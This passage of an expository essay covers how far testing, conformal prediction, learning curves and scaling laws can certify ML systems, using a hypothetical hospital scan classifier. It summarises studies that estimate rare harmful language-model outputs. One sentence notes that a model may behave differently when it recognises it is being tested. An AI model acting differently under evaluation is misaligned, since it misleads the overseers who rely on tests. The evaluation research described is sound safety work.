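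Kalra and Paddock's timetable now looks too pessimistic, but their conclusion about testing before release has held up. Waymo collected most of these miles while carrying passengers, so most of the evidence came after release. It also changed its software along the way, so the record covers more than one version of the system.

### Adding what is known before the test

Counting other evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. Bayesian statistics does this with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible failure rate is before the test. The test results shift this distribution towards the rates that fit them. But when failures are very rare or absent, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete prior.

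Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$". Many prior distributions are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove which one this is for driverless cars. If there have been no failures, it puts the whole of the favourable belief $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$, the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After $n$ trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is then at least

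$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is 90 percent confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With only 10 percent confidence, the assessor needs 476 million miles.

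The same formula gives these figures for the hospital's claim of a miss rate of at most 1 percent:

| Confidence before the test that the miss rate is at most 0.1 percent | Sick patients needed, none missed, for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |
| Classical calculation without a prior | 299 |

The saving in the first row is real, but most of the confidence was there before the test began. Testing on the hospital's ten sick patients would raise it only from 90 percent to 90.8 percent. The result therefore depends mostly on what justifies the initial 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, experience with similar systems and, above all, a simple backup system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They concede that nobody can yet prove the design of the learned parts correct. A hospital that relies on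 the network alone would find it hard to defend any figure near 90 percent, whereas one where a radiologist also reads every scan has a backup of sorts.

The method also cannot support a claim of a failure rate below $\varepsilon$, however long the test, because the stated belief contains nothing about lower rates. It becomes much stricter once failures occur. To show that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, an assessor with 90 percent prior confidence needs 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion in the RAND calculation.

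Updating the car also calls for more testing, and the amount depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 99 percent sure needs another 19 million miles to make the same claim for the new version. An assessor who is only 80 percent sure needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed in total. This is because the strong prior belief about the old version does not carry over to the new one.

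Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) apply the method directly to networks in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. They point out that a network's true error under the 0-1 loss is what safety engineers call the probability of failure on demand. Bounds from training data could in principle supply the partial belief, but those available for large networks are mostly too loose to help. The published theorems assume that the network is frozen, that cases arrive independently and that the mix of cases never changes. The paper lists relaxing these assumptions among the open problems.

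Even with those assumptions, the records have to be good enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether to overrule a driverless car. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two failures to step in. If the log records only that there were four failures, an assessor who tries to be cautious about their type may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Finding the type can be difficult, because a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. The hospital's records have the opposite gap. If nobody follows up patients whose scans the network classifies as clear, the hospital will learn of false alarms but not of most misses.

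### Choosing the threshold with the test scans

Conformal prediction adjusts a rule until a chosen error rate holds, rather than measuring the error of a finished rule. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others began to develop it in the 1990s.

The hospital has to choose the lowest score that triggers a warning to the radiologist. It could use the lowest score among the ten sick patients in the test set. If those ten and the next sick patient come from the same source in random order, each of the eleven is equally likely to have the lowest score. The probability that the next sick patient scores below the other ten, and is therefore not flagged, is then at most 1/11, or about 9 percent.

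In general, with $n$ sick patients and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, the hospital sets the threshold at the score in position $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down, counting from the lowest. The argument uses only the network's scores and holds for any sample size. It assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, which is a weaker assumption than i.i.d.

A tolerated miss rate of 1 percent requires 99 sick patients, a third of the 299 that the exact binomial method needs, because the guarantee is weaker. The 1 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 patients that the hospital might have drawn. If 100 hospitals each calibrated a network this way, about 37 would end up with a threshold whose true miss rate was above 1 percent. To reduce this to 5 hospitals in 100, each would need 299 sick patients.

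The guarantee also holds for useless networks. If the scores have nothing to do with the condition, the method sets the threshold so low that the hospital flags nearly everybody. The hospital will notice this because nearly all of the roughly 1,990 clear scans in the test set will be flagged. A second problem is harder to notice. The miss rate is again an average, now over kinds of patient, so the network may find nearly all the ordinary cases and none of the unusual ones. The hospital could set a separate threshold for the unusual form, but its test set probably contains no patients who have it.

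### Extrapolating rare failures of language models

The gap between testing and use is much larger for language models than for the hospital. Developers test a model on thousands of queries, and users then send it billions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) states that direct tests lack the statistical resolution to estimate the probability of severe but rare behaviour. Several groups have therefore tried to learn more from each test query than whether the model failed.

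A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give a harmful answer to a query it has previously answered harmlessly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. One of them, with 8 billion parameters, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely words. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities of harmful answers by drawing answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weighting each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting the original model's failures.

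Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the failure probability of each query to predict what will happen with queries that nobody has tested. They assume that the probabilities of the riskiest queries follow a regular pattern. For a query with failure probability $p$, they define the score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall along a straight line:

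$$\ln \Pr[\text{score}>\psi]\approx a\psi+b.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will have a failure probability of at least about $10^{-2.7}$, and one in 100,000 will have at least about $10^{-1.8}$. An evaluator who tested 1,000 queries and saw no failures would then predict that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will fail about one time in 60.

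Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. Over a wider range of settings, it was that close in 72 percent of cases and too low in 34 percent. These are good results for failures that had not yet happened. But a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, and the forecasts come without a stated probability of being wrong. They also extended no more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they depend on test queries and later queries coming from the same distribution.

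The method did worse on real conversations. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to user prompts labeled "toxic" to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

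Their analysis of the error explains much of this. Chance variation in the highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues. The forecast becomes too low if the line bends upwards beyond the tested range, or if later queries include a rare and risky kind that the test happened to lack. Jones and colleagues used one language model to write all the queries about a given substance, so those queries were probably more uniform than the ones real users type. The hospital's unusual form of the condition is a rare kind in this sense, so no calculation from the scores of ordinary sick patients can show how the network will handle it.

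Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its riskiest cases lie on the line, instead of changing the forecast. This cut the forecast's squared error by factors of about 60 and 14 in two artificial settings, and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

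### One test set for many networks

All the limits for a fixed rule assume that the hospital uses its test scans once. But an engineer who is unhappy with the result will change something and test again on the same scans. Suppose the hospital tries 100 networks, each of which misses 20 percent of sick patients. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 11 of them will find all ten sick patients in the test set by luck, and the hospital will probably pick one of these.

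The union bound deals with this as it did with training, by replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(N/\delta)$ for $N$ candidate networks. With 100 candidates, the margin for the overall error grows from 2.7 to 4.4 points, which is tolerable, but the upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect result on ten sick patients grows from 26 to 53 percent.

The margin depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so a large test set can be used to evaluate many models. Kawaguchi and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 test cases and a billion candidate models, the true error of every model exceeds its test error by at most 6.94 points, at 90 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin about half as large. They add that if the search depends on the test results, $N$ has to include all the models the search could have reached, not only those it did reach. An engineer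 who makes 30 successive choices between two options, each time keeping whichever does better on the test set, has tested at most 31 networks, but the search could have led to about a billion. With the hospital's 2,000 scans, the margin is then 7.7 points.

This is a worst case, and results in practice have been better. By 2019, researchers had been comparing networks on the same CIFAR10 and ImageNet test images for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both collections, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Networks that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, whereas tuning to the old images should have erased the most recent networks' lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse was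 not the main cause of the drop and that the new images were slightly harder. The drop on ImageNet was larger than any of the margins above, and it came from a change in the data that they had tried to avoid.

### A new scanner

Testing on more scans does not protect the hospital against distribution shift, because the limits hold only for cases from the same source as the test set. *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examined four systems, for driving, object tracking, speech recognition and dialogue, and found that common kinds of input corruption could make them perform much worse. The corruption had to be artificial because new labelled data are so hard to collect. When the systems rejected cases that looked unfamiliar or uncertain, performance on corrupted data improved by up to 38 percent. A hospital could use such a filter to send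 doubtful scans to a radiologist, but the filter has no guarantee for scans unlike those used to tune it.

Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues proved the standard theorem about error under distribution shift in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). For every rule $h$ in a class $H$,

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h)\le\text{error}_{\text{old}}(h)+\max_{g,g'\in H}\Big|\Pr_{\text{old}}[g\ne g']-\Pr_{\text{new}}[g\ne g']\Big|+\lambda,$$

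$$\lambda=\min_{g\in H}\big(\text{error}_{\text{old}}(g)+\text{error}_{\text{new}}(g)\big).$$

The hospital can estimate the first term with its ordinary test. The second compares how often two rules disagree on scans from the old source and on scans from the new one. Estimating it takes scans from both sources but no labels, so in principle the hospital could do it soon after installing the new scanner. But a deep network is flexible enough to recognise which scanner produced an image. The class then contains two rules that agree on every old scan and disagree on every new one, so the second term is 100 percentage points and the bound is vacuous. The bound therefore depends again on the size of the class, which the test had removed from the calculation.

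The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the single rule that does best on both sources together. Nobody can estimate it without labels from the new source. Suppose the shadow that marks the condition at the hospital comes from a harmless scar at the rural clinic, and is just as common there. The scans from the two places then look alike, and the second term is zero. But every shadow the network flags at the clinic is a false alarm, and only doctors who examine the clinic's patients can discover this. Even a correct value of $\lambda$ would give little warning, because the shadow appears in only one scan in 200 and $\lambda$ would therefore be half a percentage point.

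In practice, the theorem is mostly useful for identifying the assumption the hospital makes when it skips a new test. The safe course is to repeat the test on labelled scans from the new source, which requires another 299 sick patients to certify a miss rate below 1 percent.

### Different networks with the same test results

A shift can also reveal differences between networks that looked interchangeable. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues trained the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random starting values. The resulting networks did about equally well on an ordinary held-out test, but their results varied much more on "stress tests", which imitate conditions that might arise in use. In one experiment, networks that detected eye disease in photographs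 of the retina had nearly the same accuracy on images from familiar cameras but differed noticeably on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification when the training data and the test together do not determine which network the hospital gets. One network may recognise the condition by the shape of a shadow, and another by a mark that the old scanner leaves on scans from the ward where most of the sick patients are. As long as the hospital keeps the same scanner and wards, both networks work equally well, and the limits on their error are equally valid. With a new scanner, the second may fail completely. A larger test set from the old scanner would not tell them apart, because they give the same answers on those scans.

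With language models, even a well-chosen test can mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is in one.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend designing stress tests for the particular use and choosing among otherwise equal networks by the results. This requires knowing which changes to expect. The hospital can borrow scans from a scanner it plans to buy, but it would have no reason to borrow them from one that its supplier substitutes two years later.

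## Whether the amount of data needed can be known beforehand

A reliable forecast of how many scans a hospital needs would be more useful than a test, which reveals a shortage of data only after the hospital has paid for the scans, labels and training. Medical statisticians have worked on such forecasts since the 1990s, mostly for models far simpler than deep networks, and much of the evidence about small samples comes from their field.

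### What small samples do to predictions

*Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* examines a model, developed with data on 500 people, that estimates each patient's probability of some outcome. To see how much the estimates depended on that particular sample, the analysts used the bootstrap, which *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* describes in detail. They repeatedly drew 500 people at random from the original 500, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and refitted the model to each draw. Each refitted model is one the developers might have got from a slightly different sample.

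The refitted models performed similarly on the c-statistic, the usual overall measure. It is the share of pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without, in which the model gives the higher probability to the patient with the outcome. For 95 percent of the refitted models, it lay between 0.77 and 0.82. But the predictions for individual patients varied greatly from model to model. The c-statistic can stay steady despite this because it summarises all patients at once. If doctors treat everyone above a certain probability, whether a patient gets treatment may depend on who else was in the study. The bootstrap needs no new data, so a hospital can run it as soon as training ends.

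More data reduces the uncertainty of predictions but does not necessarily remove it for everyone. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of how uncertain a single patient's prediction is. They applied it to five kinds of model on a clinical dataset. The models performed about equally well overall, but the predictions and their uncertainty differed substantially among patients. They concluded that a prediction for one person can be very uncertain even if the model was developed with a large sample.

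Many medical models use samples that are too small by the field's own standards. The review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites a survey by Wynants and colleagues, who judged 67 percent of studies likely to be biased because of inadequate samples. *Overlooked and underpowered* covers radiomics, in which a program computes measurements from medical images and a model uses them to make predictions, much like the hospital's scoring rule. Fewer than a tenth of the studies justified their sample size. More than half of the models had too few patients to meet even a weak requirement, with a median shortfall of 100 patients, and only 12 models met a strict one.

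All of this is evidence of error or careless planning, and neither a bootstrap nor a review of published papers can show that anyone was harmed. *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility of AI-based prediction* (2025) discusses "potentially harmful consequences" for patient care. "Potentially" is accurate because an unstable prediction harms someone only if a hospital uses the model, a doctor follows it, and the decision turns out worse than the one the doctor would otherwise have made. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare the health of patients whose doctors used models trained on more and on less data. There is good evidence that small samples lead to bad predictions, but these studies don't estimate how many people were harmed.

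### Formulas for regression models

The oldest forecast is a rule of thumb, which *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* gives as at least 10 events for each predictor parameter. An event is a patient with the outcome. The paper adds that the number required depends on the context. By this rule, the hospital would need 200 sick patients, or about 40,000 random scans, for its 20-weight scoring rule, but it has only 50 sick patients. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, report later studies that put the figure at 5 to 20 events per parameter, depending on how the predictors relate to each other and how the developers constrain the weights.

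In 2019 Richard Riley and colleagues published formulas that take more of this into account. They apply to regression models, such as logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. An overfitted regression gives probabilities that are too extreme, and its developers would have to multiply its weights by a factor $S$ below 1 to correct them. Riley's group require $S$ to be at least 0.9.

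The number of patients follows from a short argument. Even if the measurements had nothing to do with the condition, fitting $P$ weights would raise a standard measure of fit, the likelihood-ratio statistic, by about $P$. The contribution of real patterns grows in proportion to the number of patients. With $S=0.9$, noise may make up at most a tenth of the total, which requires

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{P}{(S-1)\,\ln\!\left(1-R^2/S\right)}.$$

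Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation between patients that the developers expect the model to explain. For a condition that affects 1 patient in 200, $R^2$ cannot exceed about 0.061. The formula gives about 5,800 scans if the hospital expects its scoring rule to reach half of that maximum, and about 19,600 if it expects only 15 percent. Two other conditions concern how accurately the fit and the average probability are estimated, but Shamsutdinova and colleagues note that the limit on $S$ is usually the most demanding.

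The formula is attractive because the hospital can use it before collecting any data. The hospital chooses $P$ and $S$, but it has to guess $R^2$, which describes how well the finished model will work, from older studies if there are any. The formula also limits overfitting but doesn't guarantee good predictions. With 5,800 scans, about 29 of them from sick patients, the scoring rule might satisfy the formula and still miss many sick patients.

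For a million parameters, the formula gives about 290 million scans, even with the more optimistic value of $R^2$. That figure has no sound basis, because the argument behind it comes from large-sample theory, which assumes that the data far outnumber the weights and that each weight fits about one unit of noise. The networks in the random-label experiment could fit noise perfectly but still did well on real labels. Nobody knows, before training such a network, what number should replace $P$.

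The regression formula may not give a minimum for more flexible methods, even though they might be expected to need at least as much data. *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*, a review of machine learning in cancer research, compares the published samples with this minimum. *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* disputes that use. Ensemble models combine the answers of many simpler ones, and the formula overestimated the data needed in every example the paper reports. For a Canadian health survey, 100 people were enough, but the paper's own method predicted 855 and the regression formula 3,667.

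The conflict may come partly from different ideas of "enough", because a model can rank patients about as well as it ever will with far less data than it needs to give trustworthy probabilities. Shamsutdinova and colleagues also cite evaluations in which such formulas gave too low a number. A hospital that uses them for anything other than a regression cannot tell in advance whether the number will be too high or too low.

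Researchers can also estimate the sample size by simulation, without the formula. They write a program that generates artificial patients, train the intended kind of model on samples of different sizes, and look for the smallest size at which it reaches the target performance. This can be judged by two criteria. Under the mean criterion, the average model trained on $n$ patients reaches the target, so many individual models may fall short. Under the assurance criterion, a model reaches the target with a stated probability, such as 80 percent. Shamsutdinova and colleagues, who distinguish the two, expect methods whose results change a lot with small changes in the data, including deep networks, to need more data under the assurance criterion.

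Like a learning guarantee, the assurance criterion allows a chosen probability of failure. But a simulation covers only the source of patients that somebody programmed, rather than every possible source, as a guarantee does. To simulate scans of the unusual form, the hospital would already have to know what that form looks like and how often it occurs.

### Learning curves

For deep networks the usual substitute is a learning curve, which shows how performance changes with the number of training examples. Engineers train the network on growing parts of a small sample, fit a formula to the results and extend it. Most often the formula is a power law with a floor:

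$$\text{error}(n)=a\,n^{-b}+c.$$

The constant $a$ sets the height of the curve, $b$ sets how fast the error falls, and $c$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Solving for $n$ gives the amount of data needed for a target:

$$n=\left(\frac{a}{\text{target}-c}\right)^{1/b}.$$

Because $1/b$ is an exponent, a small change in $b$ has a large effect on the answer. In an invented example, several hospitals pool their archives and get scans of 400 sick patients for training, along with plenty of clear ones. They train networks on scans of 100, 200 and 400 sick patients, adjust each network to the same rate of false alarms and measure the miss rate. The networks miss 20 percent, 15.2 percent and 11.5 percent of sick patients, respectively. A power law with an exponent of 0.40 and no floor fits these results. The hospitals want a miss rate of 2 percent.

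| Curve through 20 percent at 100 sick patients | Miss rate at 400 | Sick patients needed for a miss rate of 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.45, no floor | 10.7% | 16,700 |
| Exponent 0.40, no floor | 11.5% | 31,600 |
| Exponent 0.35, no floor | 12.3% | 72,000 |
| Exponent 0.43, floor of 1 percent | 11.5% | 96,000 |
| Exponent 0.46, floor of 2 percent | 11.5% | no number is enough |

At 400 patients, neighboring curves among the top three differ by less than a point. Even with 1,000 sick patients in the test set, chance would typically shift the measured miss rate by about one point. The hospitals therefore cannot tell from the pilot whether they need 17,000 sick patients or 72,000.

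The floor is harder still to estimate. The bottom two curves match the best fit exactly at 100 and 400 patients and differ from it by no more than a tenth of a point at 200. No realistic pilot could distinguish them from the best fit, even though the target is unreachable on one of them. That curve's floor would exist if one sick patient in 50 had a scan that looks exactly like a healthy person's.

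Real image data show the same effect on a smaller scale. For *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022), Lucas, Acuna and colleagues trained networks on parts of ImageNet and fitted four kinds of curve to the results. Reaching an accuracy of 67 percent took 900,000 images. Curves fitted to the results for up to 600,000 images predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 percent, but they misjudged the number of images needed by 120,000 to 310,000. When the power law was fitted to only a tenth of ImageNet, its predictions of accuracy with more data were off by about 24 percentage points, compared with about 5 when it was fitted to half.

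Lucas and colleagues found that each kind of curve nearly always errs in the same direction. The power law tends to underestimate how much data is needed. Using several kinds of curve together gives a rough range. The researchers recommend collecting data in up to five rounds, refitting the curve after each, and adding a correction learned from earlier tasks. This advice is sensible, but the hospital can know little on the first day because the estimate becomes good only as the data come in.

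Any such fit assumes that the curve is well-behaved, meaning that it always falls with more data and each addition helps less than the last. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this in *LCDB 1.1* with 28 learning methods on 265 datasets. About 14 percent of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, nearly twice the earlier estimates. The share was 1.5 percent for decision trees and 27.9 percent for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain neural networks.

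On some of these curves, the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. For one classical method, theorists have proved that the peak is highest when the number of training examples equals the number of measurements per example. On other curves, the error gets worse with more data and never recovers, or drops suddenly after a long flat stretch. A power law fitted just before a peak or a drop would give a badly wrong forecast.

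The 14 percent figure needs some caution. The data were tables of measurements rather than images or text, and mostly small. A dummy method that ignores the measurements and always predicts the most common class had ill-behaved curves on 60 percent of datasets, so a violation can be statistically clear without mattering much. But Yan and colleagues confirmed that formulas fit significantly worse on ill-behaved curves, the curves for which a warning would be most useful.

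### Scaling laws

The most successful forecasts of this kind concern large language models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that the average loss of such models falls along a power law over many orders of magnitude. The form now in common use, which Finzi and colleagues take from work by Jordan Hoffmann's group in 2022, depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

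$$\text{loss}(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. If only the data grow, the loss levels off at $E+A/N^{\alpha}$, so beyond some point more text reduces the loss very little without a larger model. Researchers estimate the five constants by training many small models.

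Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade parameters against tokens. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, the best plan increases both at the same rate. If both exponents are 0.35, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 7 times as many parameters, 7 times as many tokens and 53 times as much computation. If both are 0.30, it takes about 10 times as many of each and about 100 times as much computation. These requirements are as sensitive to the exponent as in the hospitals' pilot, but language-model developers can fit their curves to far more data.

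Even so, the best-known forecast of data needs was wrong at first. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, but Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* that developers who relied on the earlier result trained their large models on too little text. Later work traced the disagreement to details of method, such as which parameters to count, how quickly to raise the learning rate at the start, and how carefully to choose the training settings for each model size.

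The choice of settings matters most. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and tested the laws on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 it became visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are very sensitive to their settings. Random combinations came close to the best achievable loss 7.9 percent of the time at 4 million parameters and 28.1 percent at 134 million. Many researchers had not tuned their small models well enough, and so concluded that such models do not follow scaling laws.

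Lourie and colleagues also show how far such a law can be trusted. Independent estimates of the law, each from 128 training runs at four small sizes, agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it. Far enough from the data, each forecast is mostly an estimate of $E$, and those estimates varied greatly.

The effect was large enough to reverse a conclusion. They compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models, which differ in where they rescale the numbers passing through the network. The version that did worse in the tested range was projected to overtake the other eventually if each had its own floor, but never if they shared one. They could not tell from their data which assumption was right, and they preferred the version that did better near the data and was easier to tune.

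The exponents have to be measured in such experiments because, as Simon and colleagues report, no framework can robustly predict them from the dataset and the design of the network. Some researchers attribute them to the number of independent ways in which the data vary, others to how skills of different rarity are distributed in text, and the optimizer may also affect them. A developer can forecast the loss of a large model before training it, but only after training a family of small ones on the same kind of data.

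### From average loss to particular abilities

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss, but users care whether the model can do a particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results that another group had gathered on 46 standard tasks. In 18 of them (39 percent), performance followed a simple formula in the loss that could be extended from small models to large ones.

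On some of the other 28 tasks, the models got worse as their loss improved, and on others they first improved and then declined, or the reverse. Some results were too noisy to extrapolate from, and some showed no trend. In the cases called breakthroughs, performance stayed flat and then rose steeply. When small models all perform at chance, their results can't be used to predict whether or when performance will rise.

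The details of the measurement also mattered. The team compared models trained on two collections of web text, measuring the loss once on ordinary web text and once on computer code. Switching between the two measurements reversed which collection seemed better on a test of answering questions about a passage. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second research project, where three showed clearly different trends. For example, performance on one test of common sense followed a clean law in one project but rose and fell in the other.

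As Lourie and colleagues acknowledge, these findings describe current practice and rest on existing data from two projects. Better methods may raise the 39 percent. The 2026 paper, which shares two authors with theirs, partly avoids the problem. It relies on evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they reach the same loss, whatever their size or design. An engineer choosing between two designs can then compare their losses without predicting any particular ability.

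This doesn't help someone who has to decide what data to collect. Lourie and colleagues say that the correspondence breaks when the data change, and that small experiments then have limited power to predict large-scale results. A scaling law can estimate the benefit of more text from the same source, but not whether a different source would be better. For the hospital, it could estimate the benefit of another 10,000 scans like the present ones, but not whether 1,000 scans from rural clinics would help more.

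Rare abilities and rare failures are the hardest to forecast because they barely affect average loss. If the hospital's network went from missing every scan of the unusual form to finding every one, its true error would fall by only 0.02 percentage points. A rise or fall that small would be indistinguishable from noise in any learning curve.

A separate curve for the rare cases would avoid the averaging, but fitting it requires enough of them at every sample size, and the hospital has about two in its training set. A language model's rarest failures present the same problem, because tests of several small models will probably find none, leaving no data to fit. The extrapolations from rare failures described earlier don't solve this problem, because they predict how a finished model will behave over more queries, not how a larger model will behave before it has been trained.

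### What a regularity can settle before training

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with the early laws of physics, which people found by measurement and explained only later. One of their examples is Boyle's law, by which halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. The law works very well within limits but fails when the gas is about to turn into a liquid. Someone who had only measured air at ordinary pressures could not have learned from those measurements where the law stops working. In the same way, the measured part of a learning curve cannot show where a sudden drop or breakthrough will break the pattern.

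A learning guarantee comes with stated conditions and a chosen probability of failure, but the sample sizes it gives for deep networks are far too large to use. A fitted curve gives a usable estimate, but it assumes that results will keep following the same trend as the hospital adds data. The hospitals with 400 sick patients could partly check this assumption by fitting the curve to their results for 50, 100 and 200 patients and seeing how well it predicts the result for 400. An accurate prediction would give them some confidence in the curve at 800 patients, but very little at 30,000.

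A track record could supply part of what is missing. If engineers had forecast the data needs of a hundred medical imaging projects and published how far off each forecast was, a new hospital could see how often such forecasts are wrong by a factor of two. Lucas and colleagues do a modest version of this when they learn a correction from earlier tasks. But the hospital would have to assume that its own project resembles the earlier ones, which is the i.i.d. assumption applied to whole projects instead of scans. That assumption is weakest for an unusual project, such as one involving a rare condition or a new kind of scanner.

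Imprecise forecasts can still be good enough to reject a plan. On every curve in the hospitals' table, the network needs at least 16,700 sick patients, or more than 3 million random scans. A hospital with 50 sick patients can see that it should change the task, find many more cases or keep a radiologist reading every scan, whether the true figure is 17,000 or 72,000. But to approve a plan, the hospital would have to believe that the exponent is right, that the floor is below its target and that the average does not hide a group of patients whom the network always misses. The curve does not provide good evidence for any of these.

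## The argument from missing guarantees to unassessable risk

From the hospital's difficulty in approving a plan on the first day, one might conclude that nobody can assess the risk of a deep network in advance, because the theorem that would support the assessment does not exist. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. To judge beforehand that a system will avoid harm from too little data, one must know how its error depends on the amount of data.
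2. A usable learning guarantee supplies this knowledge.
3. Deep networks have no such guarantee before training.
4. Nothing else supplies the knowledge with comparable warrant, meaning equally strong grounds.
5. So nobody can make the judgement.

The argument has a gap even if all its premises are true. The first premise requires knowledge, while the fourth is only that nothing else is as well supported as a theorem. People know many things on weaker grounds. The conclusion follows only if judging a system safe requires theorem-like grounds, and whether it does presumably depends on what happens if the judgement is wrong. "Beforehand" could also mean either before training or before use, and the premises are more plausible if it means before training.

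### Medicines, drivers and bridges

People prescribe medicines and license drivers without first requiring a theorem. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists explained how it relieves pain only in the 1970s. Driving examiners pass people after watching them for less than an hour, without a formula relating a driver's mistakes to the number of lessons. If the first premise were true as it stands, both practices would be reckless.

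They are reasonable because other evidence takes the theorem's place. A drug trial measures harm directly. Researchers give the drug to randomly chosen patients and compare them with patients who don't get it, so apart from the drug the two groups differ only by chance. Known mechanisms help doctors extend the result to people outside the trial. If the kidneys clear a drug from the blood, a doctor can foresee that it will build up in a patient with failing kidneys. The hospital has no comparable knowledge to help it predict how its network will handle the unusual form of the condition.

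Drug trials are still too small to reveal rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on sale, because it made heart attacks and strokes more likely.

The evidence for judging new drivers comes mostly from a long record of earlier ones. An examiner can assume that a learner who brakes for a pedestrian in a red coat will also brake for one in a blue coat, because other people do. Insurers know from millions of earlier drivers how often new ones crash. Networks are not reliably alike in this way, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they tested their eye-disease networks on images from an unfamiliar camera.

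These examples refute the first premise for judgements made before a network is used. They are less helpful for judgements made before it is trained, when it is like a drug that exists only as an idea. Nobody approves drugs at that stage, because a plausible mechanism is not enough. Developers usually have one in mind for the drugs that enter human trials, yet roughly nine in ten of those drugs never win approval.

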